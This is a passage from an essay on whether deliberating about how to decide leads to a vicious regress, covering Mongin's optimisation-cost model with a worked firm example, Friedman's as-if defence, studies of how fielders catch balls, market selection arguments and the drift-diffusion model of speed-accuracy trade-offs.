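In the example, the matching agent was given the simple method. Real agents have to get their policies from somewhere, and they can lose more by doing so than by calculating. Suppose an agent without a policy tries each row of the original table once and gets the results shown. Compared with using the simple method three times, she loses 6 when she acts at once and 1 when she compares methods first, for a total of 7. She would have lost only 4 by calculating the table. If the results varied between trials, she would need more of them to tell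 the rows apart.

Copying other people may take less work than calculating the best policy. Railton suggests that someone who wants to be happy could observe people like himself who seem happy and try to develop their traits and ways of thinking. But anyone who copies must choose whom to copy, and Doyle's traveller does well only if his companion really is more knowledgeable.

Somebody else can also provide the policy. Weatherson cites the artificial intelligence researcher Stuart Russell, who asks how we would program a machine with limited resources. The programmer would give the machine rules, but not necessarily the desire or the capacity to follow them self-consciously. The machine could then be a matching agent, even if its programmer had to calculate for weeks.

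All of these routes can lead to the same policy with the same value, so we can't use the distinction between calculating and matching agents to choose among them. The distinction is also little help to someone who lacks a good policy, because she could be told to have the optimal one and still not know how to get it.

Railton considered a similar complaint about objective consequentialism, that it is too vague to guide anyone in practice. He answered that it sets a definite standard, and that it is a difficult empirical question which ways of deciding best meet it. Bales admitted that he had no method for finding the right act in every case, and advised considering what has proved useful in similar situations. He thought the standard could help indirectly, because we can use it to know what to look for and to test rules of thumb. By that test, a rule is effective if accepting it increases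 the number of right acts.

Bales compared this with physics. If a man in a burning building stopped to calculate whether a jump from the first floor would kill him, he would die in the fire, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless in practice. The comparison works best for people who have time to calculate before the fire, such as engineers who design escape ladders. The man benefits from the laws only if someone has already applied them and left a ladder he can reach.

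Similarly, a researcher with thousands of savers' records could use the standard to test whether people who spend an hour on the decision do better, once time and effort are counted, than people who spend ten minutes. The saver herself cannot run that test, and trying to would take far more time and effort than the result could be worth to her. The most anyone can offer her is a rule of thumb, which she must accept or reject without first finding out whether it is optimal.

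## Whether optimisation undermines itself when it counts its own cost

The calculating agent in the invented example spent 4 working out a table of policies, and the table did not include that 4. He could have drawn up a larger table that did, but the larger table would have had its own cost. Mongin builds on this difficulty to argue that optimising (choosing the option with the highest value) can be positively irrational.

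Many economists hold that rational agents always optimise. Herbert Simon, who pioneered the study of decision making with limited time and computing power, disagreed, because satisficing may be more sensible when optimising is too hard. Mongin reads Simon as still accepting that optimising is one way of being rational. Mongin calls this the conciliatory account, and in 1984 he used the regress to support it. He later came to doubt it, and in *L'optimisation est-elle un critère de rationalité individuelle ?* (1993) he asked whether the optimising model is a model of rational decision making at all. In 2000 he answered that in some circumstances it is not, though he thought only the regress, of the three arguments he examined, supported this answer.

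### The model

Mongin adapted his model from a more abstract framework that he had developed with Bernard Walliser. It has a finite set E of states of the world, of which there are at least two, and a finite set D of decisions. U(e, d) is the utility of decision d in state e. A first-level rule assigns a decision to every state. The best such rule, r₁, assigns to each state the decision with the highest utility there:

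U(e, r₁(e)) = the maximum of U(e, d) over all decisions d in D.

This is the textbook account of optimising, and it treats rules as free. Mongin then introduces a cost, C₁(e, r), of using a first-level rule r in state e. The agent now has to find, for each state, the first-level rule that is best once this cost is subtracted. A second-level rule therefore assigns a first-level rule to every state. The best second-level rule, r₂, assigns to each state e the rule r that gives the highest value of

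U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r).

To find what the agent finally does in state e, we apply two rules in turn. The second-level rule r₂ gives a first-level rule, r₂(e), and applying that rule to e gives the decision r₂(e)(e).

Second-level rules also have costs, which Mongin calls C₂, but the problem that r₂ solves leaves them out. A third-level problem includes them, but its solution has a cost C₃, which appears only at the fourth level. In general, the problem at level n subtracts the costs of the level n − 1 rules it compares, but not the cost of the level n rule that solves it, so no problem in the series includes the cost of solving it.

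Mongin simplifies the model in two ways. First, he counts only the cost of calculating the solution to a well-defined problem. He leaves out the cost of setting up the problem, such as finding out what the alternatives are, though he thinks a fuller model should include it. Second, the agent optimises at every level. In a more radical version of the regress, the agent would discover at some level that it should satisfice instead of optimising, but Mongin considers that version much harder to analyse.

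### When the series settles

Mongin proposes a convergence test, by which a regress of decisions is harmless if the recommendation settles at some level and vicious if it never settles. The result depends on the costs and utilities, so the same theory can pass in one situation and fail in another.

In the model, the second level supports the first if r₂(e) = r₁, meaning that the agent would choose the same first-level rule whether or not it counted the cost of using the rule. Mongin points out that nothing guarantees this. Nothing guarantees even the weaker condition r₂(e)(e) = r₁(e), which requires only that the agent make the same decision.

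### A firm that pays two wages

Mongin illustrates the model with a firm whose only input is labour. The state is the wage, and U is the firm's profit. The firm employs programmers to work out how much to produce, and pays them the same wage as its other workers.

In this version, with invented figures, the wage is either €5 or €15 an hour. A large batch takes 8 hours to make and sells for €160, and a small batch takes 2 hours and sells for €100. At €5 an hour, the profit is 160 − 40 = €120 on the large batch and 100 − 10 = €90 on the small one. At €15, it is 160 − 120 = €40 on the large batch and 100 − 30 = €70 on the small one. So r₁ is the rule "make a large batch at the low wage and a small one at the high wage", or "follow the wage" for short.

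Now suppose a rule with two different outputs takes an hour of programming each time the firm uses it, and a rule with one output takes none. The hour costs €5 or €15, depending on the wage. The table gives the firm's profit after this cost.

| First-level rule | Profit when the wage is €5 | Profit when the wage is €15 |
|---|---|---|
| Always large | **€120** | €40 |
| Always small | €90 | **€70** |
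| Follow the wage | €115 | €55 |
| Small at the low wage, large at the high wage | €85 | €25 |

"Follow the wage" is no longer the best rule in either state. When the wage is low, "always large" leads to the same batch and saves €5. When it is high, "always small" leads to the same batch and saves €15. So r₂ is the second-level rule "adopt 'always large' at the low wage and 'always small' at the high wage".

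But r₂ also varies with the wage. If such a rule takes an hour of programming at this level too, r₂ brings only €115 at the low wage and €55 at the high wage. At the third level, the firm can avoid that hour by using a constant second-level rule. When the wage is low, "adopt 'always large' whatever the wage" brings €120, and when it is high, "adopt 'always small' whatever the wage" brings €70. The third-level rule r₃ therefore varies with the wage too, so at the fourth level it earns less than a constant rule by the same margins, and the pattern repeats at every level after that.

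Mongin's general result assumes that, at every level, a rule costs more to implement the more distinct decisions it includes. He concludes that either r₁ is constant, meaning that it gives the same decision in every state, or the regress does not converge in any state. The proof follows the same steps as the example. If r₁ is not constant, then in any state a constant rule gives the same decision at lower cost, so the second-level rule does not select r₁. The second-level rule picks different constant rules in different states, so it is not constant either, and the third-level rule does not select it. The same argument applies at each further level.

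In the example, the wage affects the costs at every level, for instance because the same programmers do a new calculation at each stage. Mongin notes that this is a special feature of the example. Without it, he writes, the regress would "completely change in character".

### What the firm actually makes

The firm's batches, however, are the same at every level. When the wage is low, the firm makes a large batch under r₁. Under the second-level rule it adopts "always large", which also leads to a large batch, as does every later rule in the series. When the wage is high, the firm makes a small batch at every level. So r₂(e) differs from r₁ in both states, but r₂(e)(e) = r₁(e), which means that counting the costs changes the rule without changing the action.

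The same holds for any firm in which all the constant rules at a given level cost the same in a given state. We can check this one level at a time.

1. At the second level, for every first-level rule there is a constant rule that leads to the same decision in the current state and costs no more. The agent therefore only has to compare constant rules.
2. Since the constant rules cost the same, the best one is the one that leads to the decision with the highest utility. That is the decision r₁ already gave.
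3. At the third level, for every second-level rule there is likewise a constant one that picks the same first-level rule in the current state and costs no more. These constant rules also cost the same, so the best one picks the first-level rule that was best at the second level. The decision is unchanged, and the same steps apply at every higher level.

Someone also still has to tell the states apart. "Always large" is cheap because a firm can follow it without knowing the wage, but someone has to know the wage to adopt "always large" when it is low and "always small" when it is high. The hour of programming therefore moves from the first level to the second, and up again at each later level. A firm that used r₂ would make the same batches as a firm that used r₁ and pay for the same hour of programming, so both would be left with €115 or €55. To get €120 and €70, a firm would have to make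 the right batch at each wage without anyone spending time finding out which wage applied.

The higher profits appear in the table because Mongin's second-level problem chooses a rule separately for each state, as if the agent already knew which state it was in. An agent who knows that the wage is low doesn't need instructions about high wages. The value V(π) of a deliberation policy, by contrast, is an average over situations and includes the cost of telling them apart. If the two wages are equally likely, "follow the wage" brings (115 + 55) ÷ 2 = €85 on average. "Always large" brings (120 + 40) ÷ 2 = €80, and "always small" also brings (90 + 70) ÷ 2 = €80. Rule r₂ brings €85 once we include the hour of programming it needs, and so does every later rule in the series, so they all tie with "follow the wage" for first place.

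If the firm hired a consultant to calculate these averages, they would not include her fee, so Mongin's point still applies to a calculating agent. A matching agent, such as a firm that followed the wage because its founder always had, would pay only for the programmer's hour.

### Costs that change the action

Mongin's assumption does not specify how the costs of constant rules compare, and this matters. Suppose that large batches need an elaborate production schedule, so that "always large" takes 7 hours of programming, each rule with two outputs takes 8, and "always small" still takes none. These figures satisfy his assumption, because both rules with two outputs take longer to program than either constant rule.

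When the wage is low, "always large" now brings 120 − 35 = €85, "follow the wage" brings 120 − 40 = €80, and "always small" brings €90. When the wage is high, "always small" brings €70 and all the other rules make a loss. So the best second-level rule adopts "always small" at both wages. This time, counting the cost changes the action at the low wage, where the firm used to make a large batch.

But the regress also converges, even though the first-level rule r₁ was not constant. The second-level rule is now constant, so if all constant rules cost the same from that level on, nothing displaces it at the third level or later. Mongin's general result therefore needs a further condition, such as that constant rules at the same level cost the same. The proof works with that condition, but then the action never changes.

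The regress would be most damaging if the action kept changing forever, and invented costs can have this effect. In the example with the elaborate schedule, the low-wage figures at the second level are €85 for a large batch and €90 for a small one. Suppose rules leading to a small batch cost €10 more at the third level than rules leading to a large one. The figures become €85 and €80, so the large batch is better. If the extra €10 falls on the large batch at the fourth level, they become €75 and €80, and the small batch is better again. If the costs alternated like this without end, the regress would never settle which batch the firm should make. It is hard to see why real programming costs would alternate in this way.

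If we judge an agent by its behaviour, it therefore matters a great deal whether the regress changes the action or only the rule. An observer who recorded the wages, the batches and the programming bill could not tell whether a firm used r₁ or r₂ without seeing how it organised the programmer's work. If a firm makes the right batches at the lowest cost available to it, an endless series of equally good descriptions of what it does seems a weak reason to call it irrational.

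Mongin briefly considers a test closer to this view, which would call a regress harmless if the first-level decisions, or the utilities, approach a limit. He considers this less plausible than requiring the recommendation to stop changing at some level, but gives no reason. One possible reason is that rationality may depend on how an agent decides as well as on what it does. Elsewhere in the paper, Mongin discusses Simon's idea of procedural rationality, which is the rationality of the process that produced a choice rather than of the choice itself. Someone who cares about the process can object that an optimising firm never arrives at a rule it would still endorse after counting that rule's cost.

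### Reflective coherence

Such a firm lacks what Mongin calls reflective coherence. An application of a decision principle is reflectively coherent when the principle leads to the same conclusions whether the agent applies it only to the circumstances or also to the way in which it was applied to them. The regress objection is that optimisation can fail this test.

Mongin thinks that anyone who acts on a principle should check whether their way of using it is consistent with the principle. His example from ethics is someone who tries to make a society tolerant by killing its intolerant members, which undermines the aim even if it might seem efficient. Similarly, he thinks that if an application of a decision principle is reflectively incoherent, this is a good reason to give up the principle, at least in those circumstances.

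The comparison suits a firm that spends more on programming than it gains from better output, because the way such a firm pursues profit reduces it. The comparison is less apt for the firm in the first example. That firm does not undermine its aim when it follows the wage, since no policy available to it brings more than €85 on average. It always reaches the same conclusion about what to make but never about which rule to use, so whether it is reflectively coherent depends on which of these we count as the conclusion of its principle.

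### Whether the objection is relevant and fair

Mongin discussed the regress with economists and philosophers, and found that they usually defended optimisation in one of three ways. Some deny that the regress matters to whether a decision principle is good. Mongin replies that it may be irrelevant to whether an optimising model accurately describes or predicts behaviour. He thinks this explains why Simon, whose work was mainly descriptive, never discussed the regress. Another economist, Sidney Winter, raised the issue in 1975 when he wrote of an "optimization which takes account of its own cost". But Mongin does not see how one can ask whether agents ought to optimise without asking what happens when they apply the principle to their own optimising.

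This reply is effective against someone who recommends optimising as a procedure. It is less effective against someone who, like Bales, offers a standard of correctness and leaves open how agents should meet it. On that view, the standard applies directly to the firm's policy, including its costs, and the firm does not have to apply the standard itself.

Others accept that reflective coherence matters but object that every decision principle has the same problem. Since Mongin does not count an infinite series as an objection in itself, they must claim that the other principles also generate series that never settle. Mongin answers that this would be a poor defence even if it were true, because it would show only that optimisation is as unjustified as its rivals.

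He also doubts that it is true. An agent could follow the routine "optimise up to some level, and at every higher level approve the rule from the level below". Its series settles immediately, because the agent stops recalculating. Mongin admits that such a routine may be grossly inefficient and that the comparison is crude.

In the first example the routine is efficient. A firm that optimised once at the first level and then approved the result would follow the wage and make €85 on average, which is the best available. But a firm could be just as stable by deciding to make small batches and approving that decision at every higher level, whatever its costs. Reflective coherence is therefore not enough to make a principle rational, and it is only a weak reason for preferring a routine to optimisation.

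Mongin writes that the regress gives him an argument and "alas" not an impossibility theorem, and that the argument is effective only if the burden of proof lies with those who think optimising is rational. He claims only that optimising is sometimes irrational, not that it always is. He hopes to leave readers with the impression that the view he attacks is less plausible than its opposite.

### From the agent to the theorist

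The remaining defence is that people reason through only a few levels and, beyond some point, cannot even say what the options are, let alone what resources each would use. If so, the defender concludes, it is impossible to settle whether optimisation is reflectively coherent.

Mongin objects that this assumes people must go through the levels one after another. He also thinks the defence defeats itself, because anyone who offers it has accepted that the case for optimisation depends on reflective coherence. If nobody can settle whether optimisation is coherent, nobody can settle whether that case succeeds.

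Mongin then considers economists who do not take their models literally. They may treat an agent's utility function as real but its decision costs as a device of the model, treat the costs as real only up to some level, or treat neither the utility function nor the costs as real. On these readings, it does not matter that people cannot conceive of a fourth-level cost, because the economist never claimed that they calculate with one. Mongin argues that this only moves the difficulty from the agent to the economist. He had worded his model to allow for this, noting in parentheses that it is the theorist who attributes the cost C₁ to the agent, and that the agent must find a second-level rule "according to the theorist".

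His argument is a dilemma. Suppose an economist says that people optimise up to level 3 and cannot define costs beyond it. She may mean that they optimise up to level 3 and no further. But then they may be spending far too much on their third-level decisions, so they may not be optimising, and hers is not really an optimising theory. Or she may mean that they also optimise at levels 4, 5 and so on without being aware of it. To explain what that means, she has to assume well-defined costs at all those levels. This gives her an infinite series, and she has to ask whether it settles.

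The firm is an example of how this could happen. An economist sees that it makes large batches when the wage is low and small batches when the wage is high, and she describes it as maximising profit by adjusting batch size to the wage. A colleague reminds her of the programmer's hour. If she leaves the hour out, she is calling the firm optimal while ignoring one of its costs. If she includes it, the best rule is r₂, and her colleague can then ask about the cost of r₂. She cannot reply that nobody at the firm has heard of second-level rules, because the description is hers, not the firm's.

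This need not worry her if she only wants to predict the batches and the constant rules all cost the same, since the prediction is then the same at every level. But when large batches need an elaborate schedule, the first-level prediction at the low wage is a large batch and the second-level prediction is a small one. An economist who stops at the first level therefore needs some reason to think the costs she leaves out would not change her prediction.

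The dilemma also supposes that an agent is optimal only if it optimises at one level after another. The economist could say instead that the firm's policy has the highest value of all those available, once each policy's value includes its own costs. This does not imply that the firm solves a problem at any level, so she need not say at which level it stops. She must still specify the available policies and show that one of them is best, which is easy for a firm with two wages and two batch sizes but harder for an endless list of ever more elaborate policies. Lipman is more optimistic than Mongin that the modeller's series reaches a limit.

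The economist can also give up the claim that the firm is rational. Mongin grants that theories of maximisation can be worth having for their generality, mathematical simplicity and elegance, and because they suggest fruitful research, whether or not it is rational to maximise. An economist who uses them for these reasons can stop at the first level whenever that level predicts well enough. But she cannot then argue that the firm must be rational because her model describes it as optimising.

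## The as-if defence of optimisation

As-if optimisation is the practice of describing behaviour as the solution of an optimisation problem without claiming that the agent solves the problem. For example, an economist who says that a firm maximises profit may mean only that its output is what it would be if somebody at the firm maximised profit. Friedman (1953) gave the best-known defence of this practice in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*.

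### Leaves, billiards and firms

Friedman began with the law that a body in a vacuum falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. The formula is also very accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof, so the ball behaves as if it were falling in a vacuum, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. At the same pressure, the formula is very inaccurate for a feather. Friedman concluded that we have to test the formula by dropping things and measuring, not by asking whether 15 pounds per square inch is close enough to zero. We then have to specify when the formula works, and he counted that specification as part of the theory.

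Friedman then made up a hypothesis about trees. Leaves are positioned as if each one sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. This implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so or not at all on the northern slope of a hill, and that is what we find. Leaves can't do any of these things, but Friedman thought this did not matter because the hypothesis concerns only where the leaves are.

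His human example, which he had already used in a 1948 article with Savage, is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, judged the angles accurately by eye and calculated very fast. We don't have to believe that he does any of this, and if we asked him how he decides where to hit the ball, he might say that he just figures it out. We can trust the hypothesis because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert.

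Friedman likewise argued that firms behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until the extra cost equalled the extra revenue. A businessman may say that he just charges his average cost, but Friedman found this about as helpful as the billiard player's answer. He relied instead on the hypothesis's record in past applications and on an argument from competition. A firm prospers when its behaviour is consistent with maximising returns and loses resources when it is not, whatever determines that behaviour, even habit or chance.

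The economist Alchian (1950) had published the argument from competition three years earlier in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, using the example of plants that grow towards the sunny side of buildings. Friedman acknowledged the similarity but said he had arrived at his leaf example independently. The two disagreed about how much competition can achieve.

### Thinking for the right length of time

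Friedman's examples are about what agents do, but the defence extends easily to how long they think. Suppose that t hours of thought about her savings improve a saver's result by 60√t euros on average, and that she values an hour of her time at €15. Her net gain is

60√t − 15t,

which is highest at t = 4, where it is 120 − 60 = €60. If her time becomes worth €30 an hour, the best length is one hour, with a net gain of 60 − 30 = €30. An economist could therefore predict that doubling the value of the saver's time will cut her deliberation to a quarter. The saver need not know any of this. The claim is only that she thinks for as long as she would if she had solved the problem of how long to think.

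If the claim is true, she is a matching agent, at least in how long she thinks, and so escapes the regress of calculation. But people may make such a claim to predict how long she will think, to explain why she thinks for that long, or to justify her thinking for that long. Evidence that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

### Prediction

The as-if defence is strong when the aim is prediction. An economist who wants to know how savers will respond to higher wages can use the formula as long as it predicts well, and Friedman is right that she need not first find out how savers actually decide.

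The economist needs to measure the saver's costs of deliberation separately from how long she deliberates, because any length of deliberation is optimal for some cost of time. If the saver thinks for one hour when the economist predicted four, the economist can always say that her time must have been worth €30, or that she dislikes arithmetic. Friedman would not have accepted this, because he required a hypothesis to make predictions that evidence could contradict. The economist could estimate the value of the saver's time from some other choice, such as what she pays to avoid a queue. Experimenters who study how long people deliberate can avoid part of the problem by setting the payoffs and the price of time themselves.

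Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, objects to judging a theory by its predictive success alone. A good engineering approximation for one setting may be a poor general theory, and he wants a theory of the firm that explains when profit maximisation is a reasonable working assumption. Friedman could agree with much of this, since he also wanted economists to specify when their formulas work. But he gave little guidance on how to do this except by experience. Someone who knows why a feather falls slowly can make a good guess about how a parachute will fall before testing one, and knowing how people deliberate might similarly help an economist judge in advance when a formula will work.

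Friedman also noted that a more accurate theory can take more resources to use, so its user must weigh the extra accuracy against the extra resources. An economist studying how much people think before they act must therefore decide how much thought to give that question. This lends some support to Mongin's claim that the difficulty moves from the agent to the theorist.

### How fielders catch a ball

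Catching a ball is a good test of the defence, because researchers can film the process as well as the result. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a man who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Psychologists have since found a simple rule that a fielder can follow to reach the ball without solving the equations.

The rule uses the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. In an invented example with no air resistance, a ball stays in the air for four seconds and lands 40 metres away, so it travels 10 metres a second horizontally. If we ignore the fielder's height and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball's height after t seconds is 5t(4 − t) metres. The table gives the tangent for fielders in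 different places.

| Time | Height of the ball | Standing where it will land | Standing 10 m too far back | Standing 10 m too close | Starting 10 m too far back, running in at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 1.50 | 0.75 | directly overhead | 1.20 |

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent rises by the same amount every second. The rise slows down for a fielder who is too far back and speeds up for one who is too close. The last fielder starts in the wrong place but runs at a speed that keeps the tangent rising steadily, and he reaches the landing place exactly when the ball does. So a fielder can get to the ball by following the rule "run forward if the rise is slowing, run back if it is speeding up", without knowing where or when the ball will land.

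In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls fired towards them by a bowling machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent at zero, as the rule requires. This takes a fielder through the right place just as the ball drops to catching height. The rule works however air resistance affects the ball's flight, whereas a fielder who calculated the landing place would have to allow for it.

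A fielder who had calculated the landing place could run straight there and wait. The rule predicts that he will still be running when the ball comes down, so the filmed runs count against the view that fielders calculate the spot and sprint to it. They do not rule out calculation altogether, because a fielder who knew where the ball would land might also run in at 2.5 metres a second to save energy, and he would see the tangent rise just as steadily.

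Balls hit to one side provide more evidence. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, proposed that fielders run so that the ball appears to move along a straight line in their view. This typically takes them along a slightly curved path, although the shortest way to the landing place would be straight. The paths fielders ran supported the proposal.

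Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality*, pointed out that fielders who catch the ball would run along similar paths whether they calculated its landing place or followed either rule. So they had people chase virtual balls and altered the balls' vertical motion in mid-flight. The results fitted the steady-tangent rule, but not the straight-line rule or the idea that fielders predict the landing place.

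A defender of as-if models could reply that the calculation was only meant to predict where fielders end up, and that it does this well. This is a fair reply if we care only about catches, but it helps less when the defence is applied to deliberation. How long people think, and by what method, corresponds to the fielder's path rather than to his catch. An economist who claims that people deliberate optimally is making a claim about the process, and so cannot dismiss evidence about the process as irrelevant.

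The experiments are about running. They show that an equally good rule for deciding when to stop thinking is possible without a calculation at the level above, but not that people have one. For example, a saver might stop when another ten minutes of work no longer changes her figure much. How close this rule comes to the best policy depends on the problems she faces.

### Explanation and market selection

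In the case of the leaves, Friedman offered an explanation as well as a prediction. Sunlight contributes to their growth, so more leaves survive where there is more sun. He preferred this account to the made-up hypothesis that leaves seek to maximise their sunlight, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. Growth explains where the leaves are, and the maximising hypothesis is a convenient summary of the result.

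Friedman's account of firms relies on market selection in the same way. Vromen argues in *Competition as an evolutionary process* that if Friedman's essay contains a realist view of economic behaviour, it is his belief that a selection mechanism operates in competitive markets. So any explanation the as-if claim offers for firms' behaviour depends on whether selection really makes them behave optimally.

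Alchian did not think that selection must produce optimal behaviour. In his view, firms survive by making a profit, not by making the largest possible profit. They need only do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. The agent in the earlier example could act at once for a net value of 50, think by a simple method for 56, or compare methods first for 55. If three firms used these policies and each needed 52 to stay in business, the second and third would survive. If no firm had found the simple method, the one that compared methods would lead the market, and selection could not improve on it.

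Alchian also doubted that firms could find the optimum by trial and error. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. A firm's long survival is also weak evidence that it made good decisions. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we cannot tell until we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

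Deliberation makes the claim about selection harder to establish, because firms must also pay for the information they use in deciding. *Information and Economic Analysis* credits Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) with pointing out the regress this creates. A firm that chooses its output perfectly may still be far from maximising profit if it spends too much on analysts, so Friedman's argument needs selection to favour firms that maximise profit after paying for their decisions.

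The best reply is that a firm's profit is already net of decision costs, because the firm pays its analysts out of the same revenue as its other workers. If more profitable firms grow faster, then the firms that spread are those that do well after paying for their thinking, and nobody has to work out how much thinking is worthwhile. This answers the regress of calculation, because selection depends on the results of policies over years and doesn't require anyone to solve a higher-level problem first.

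It remains to be shown that selection reaches the optimum. Winter later recalled that when he examined Friedman's argument in simple models of an industry, he found that the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), a survey of later work, describes a favourable case that Winter analysed with Richard Nelson. If prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, firms that maximise profit accumulate earnings fastest and eventually dominate.

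In a real market, however, prices change as firms grow, and *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models this. Firms in the model could pay for their inputs only from retained earnings. Under reasonable conditions, only profit maximisers survived, as Friedman would expect. But when some firms grew, their output changed prices and therefore which firms were most profitable. The market could cycle without ever settling at the outcome that economists derive by assuming that every firm maximises profit. So even if selection removes bad policies, a model containing only optimal firms may predict the market wrongly.

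When profits are uncertain, selection may not even favour the maximisers. The 2007 survey reports a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that a firm maximising the expected value of its dividends will keep only a limited reserve and pay out the rest, so a run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve. A more cautious firm would earn its owners less on average but be more likely to survive. The survey also mentions a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which some traders pay for information and those who don't still survive. Better-informed decisions therefore need not drive out worse-informed ones when information has a price.

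The economist Stephen Enke offered a narrower defence in 1951, arguing that where firms compete actively, rather than each having a small monopoly, only those close to the optimum will earn enough to survive in the long run. This is plausible for a bakery with ten rivals on the same street, but much less so for a person deciding how much to save, because competition doesn't eliminate people who spend an extra evening on the decision. Learning or biological evolution may have shaped how long people think, but a defender would need separate evidence for this, and Alchian's grasshopper example applies to learning as well.

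### What the model leaves out

Economists who use as-if models can also neglect to study how people decide. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) criticised behavioural economists, who had promised more psychological realism than Friedman offered, for this neglect. They argued that these researchers often add parameters to a utility function until it fits people's choices, without examining how people made them. For example, a researcher may add a penalty for inequality to explain why people share money, and so describe them as maximising an even more complicated function. Herbert Simon similarly complained in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* that once economists assumed that agents are rational maximisers, findings about human thinking had no place in their analysis.

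Applied to the regress, the objection is that saying "she thinks for as long as she would if she had solved the problem" doesn't explain how she does it. She might use a good stopping rule, copy her sister, or happen to run out of patience after four hours. These processes would lead to different behaviour if her circumstances changed, just as the different accounts of catching predicted different behaviour when Fink and colleagues altered the ball's flight.

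Defenders of as-if models can reply that we need to know what a process achieves as well as how it works. The steady-tangent rule looks arbitrary until we learn that it takes the fielder to the ball. Berg and Gigerenzer recommend judging strategies by how well they suit the environments in which people use them, and an optimisation model can help by showing how much a better strategy would have gained. This reply justifies using the model as a benchmark for the saver's stopping rule, but we still have to find out what rule she uses.

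### Justification

Friedman was writing about positive economics, which deals with what is rather than what ought to be, and he did not claim that his argument justifies anyone's decisions. A leaf may be in the sunniest position available, but that does not make it rational. Anyone who wants to infer from the success of an as-if model that agents are rational needs further premises.

Alchian's best example shows that people can appear to have chosen wisely when they chose at random. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were just lucky, though we might call them wise and far-sighted. If the petrol is then moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers can drive on. To an observer, the drivers seem to have responded to the news by switching roads, although nobody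 has changed route.

An economist could correctly predict how the traffic as a whole adapts and still be wrong to say that any driver adapts. The same can happen in an industry. Alchian supposed that every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise. Firms that happen to use less labour would still be more likely to survive, so the average firm would come to use less, as if managers had recalculated.

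Even an accurate model of a single person would show that she is rational only given two further premises. The first is that the costs in the model are her real costs. If the economist chose €15 an hour only because it makes four hours optimal, the result doesn't show that the saver is rational. The second is that deliberating in the best way is enough for rationality, whether or not she has any reason to think that her way is best. The as-if claim cannot support this second premise, because it would be equally true of someone who arrived at the same policy by luck.

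The as-if defence deals with only part of the regress. Agents such as the fielders can do well without first calculating how, so the series of calculations need not start. But the rule the fielders use shows this, as the process of selection would in a market. The words "as if" add nothing, because they fit an agent who calculates unconsciously just as well as one who follows a simple rule.

If a friend asks why four hours was a reasonable time for the saver to spend, saying that the saver behaved as though she had worked it out doesn't answer the question. An economist who knew her real costs could give a reason by saying that four hours was in fact best for her. But that reason depends on a standard of correctness of the kind Bales defended. It would hold even if every other saver thought for far too long and the as-if model predicted only her behaviour.

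## How closely human deliberation matches the optimum

To say how long the saver should think about her retirement, we would need to know how much each hour of thought improves her savings figure and what that hour is worth to her. In a laboratory, though, an experimenter can set a task's rewards, delays and difficulty, compute the best deliberation policy for it, and test whether people match that policy.

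The most precise evidence comes from choices that take about a second, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Looking longer makes each judgement more reliable but leaves time for fewer of them.

### When to stop looking

Psychologists often describe these choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a score starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right", and falls with evidence for "left". The person answers "right" when the score reaches an upper threshold and "left" when it reaches a lower one the same distance from zero. If the thresholds are close to zero, answers are fast but often wrong, because noise in the evidence can be enough to carry the score to the wrong one. The deliberation policy is therefore a single number, the height of the threshold.

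Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2009), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested whether people use the threshold that brings the most rewards per unit of time. If each correct answer earns one reward, the reward rate is

RR = (1 − ER) ÷ (DT + T₀ + D + ER × Dₚ).

ER is the error rate, DT is the average decision time, and T₀ is the time it takes to see the dots and press a key. D is the delay before the next trial, and Dₚ is any extra delay after an error.

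The model predicts errors and decision times from the clarity of the signal, a, and the threshold, z. If we measure z as the number of seconds the score would take to reach the threshold without noise, then

ER = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2az)) and DT = z × (1 − 2ER).

Suppose a is 5, T₀ is 0.3 seconds and D is 1.7 seconds, with no extra delay after errors. Each trial then includes 2 seconds that aren't spent deciding.

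| Threshold z | Errors | Decision time | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 s | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.05 s | 21.4 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.15 s | 24.6 |
| **0.29** | 5% | 0.26 s | **25.2** |
| 0.4 | 2% | 0.39 s | 24.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 0.60 s | 23.0 |

Going from 0.2 to 0.29 adds about a tenth of a second per trial and prevents seven errors in a hundred. Going on to 0.4 adds slightly more time and prevents only about three more, so only the first increase is worth the time.

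We can also find the best threshold directly by setting the derivative of RR to zero, which gives

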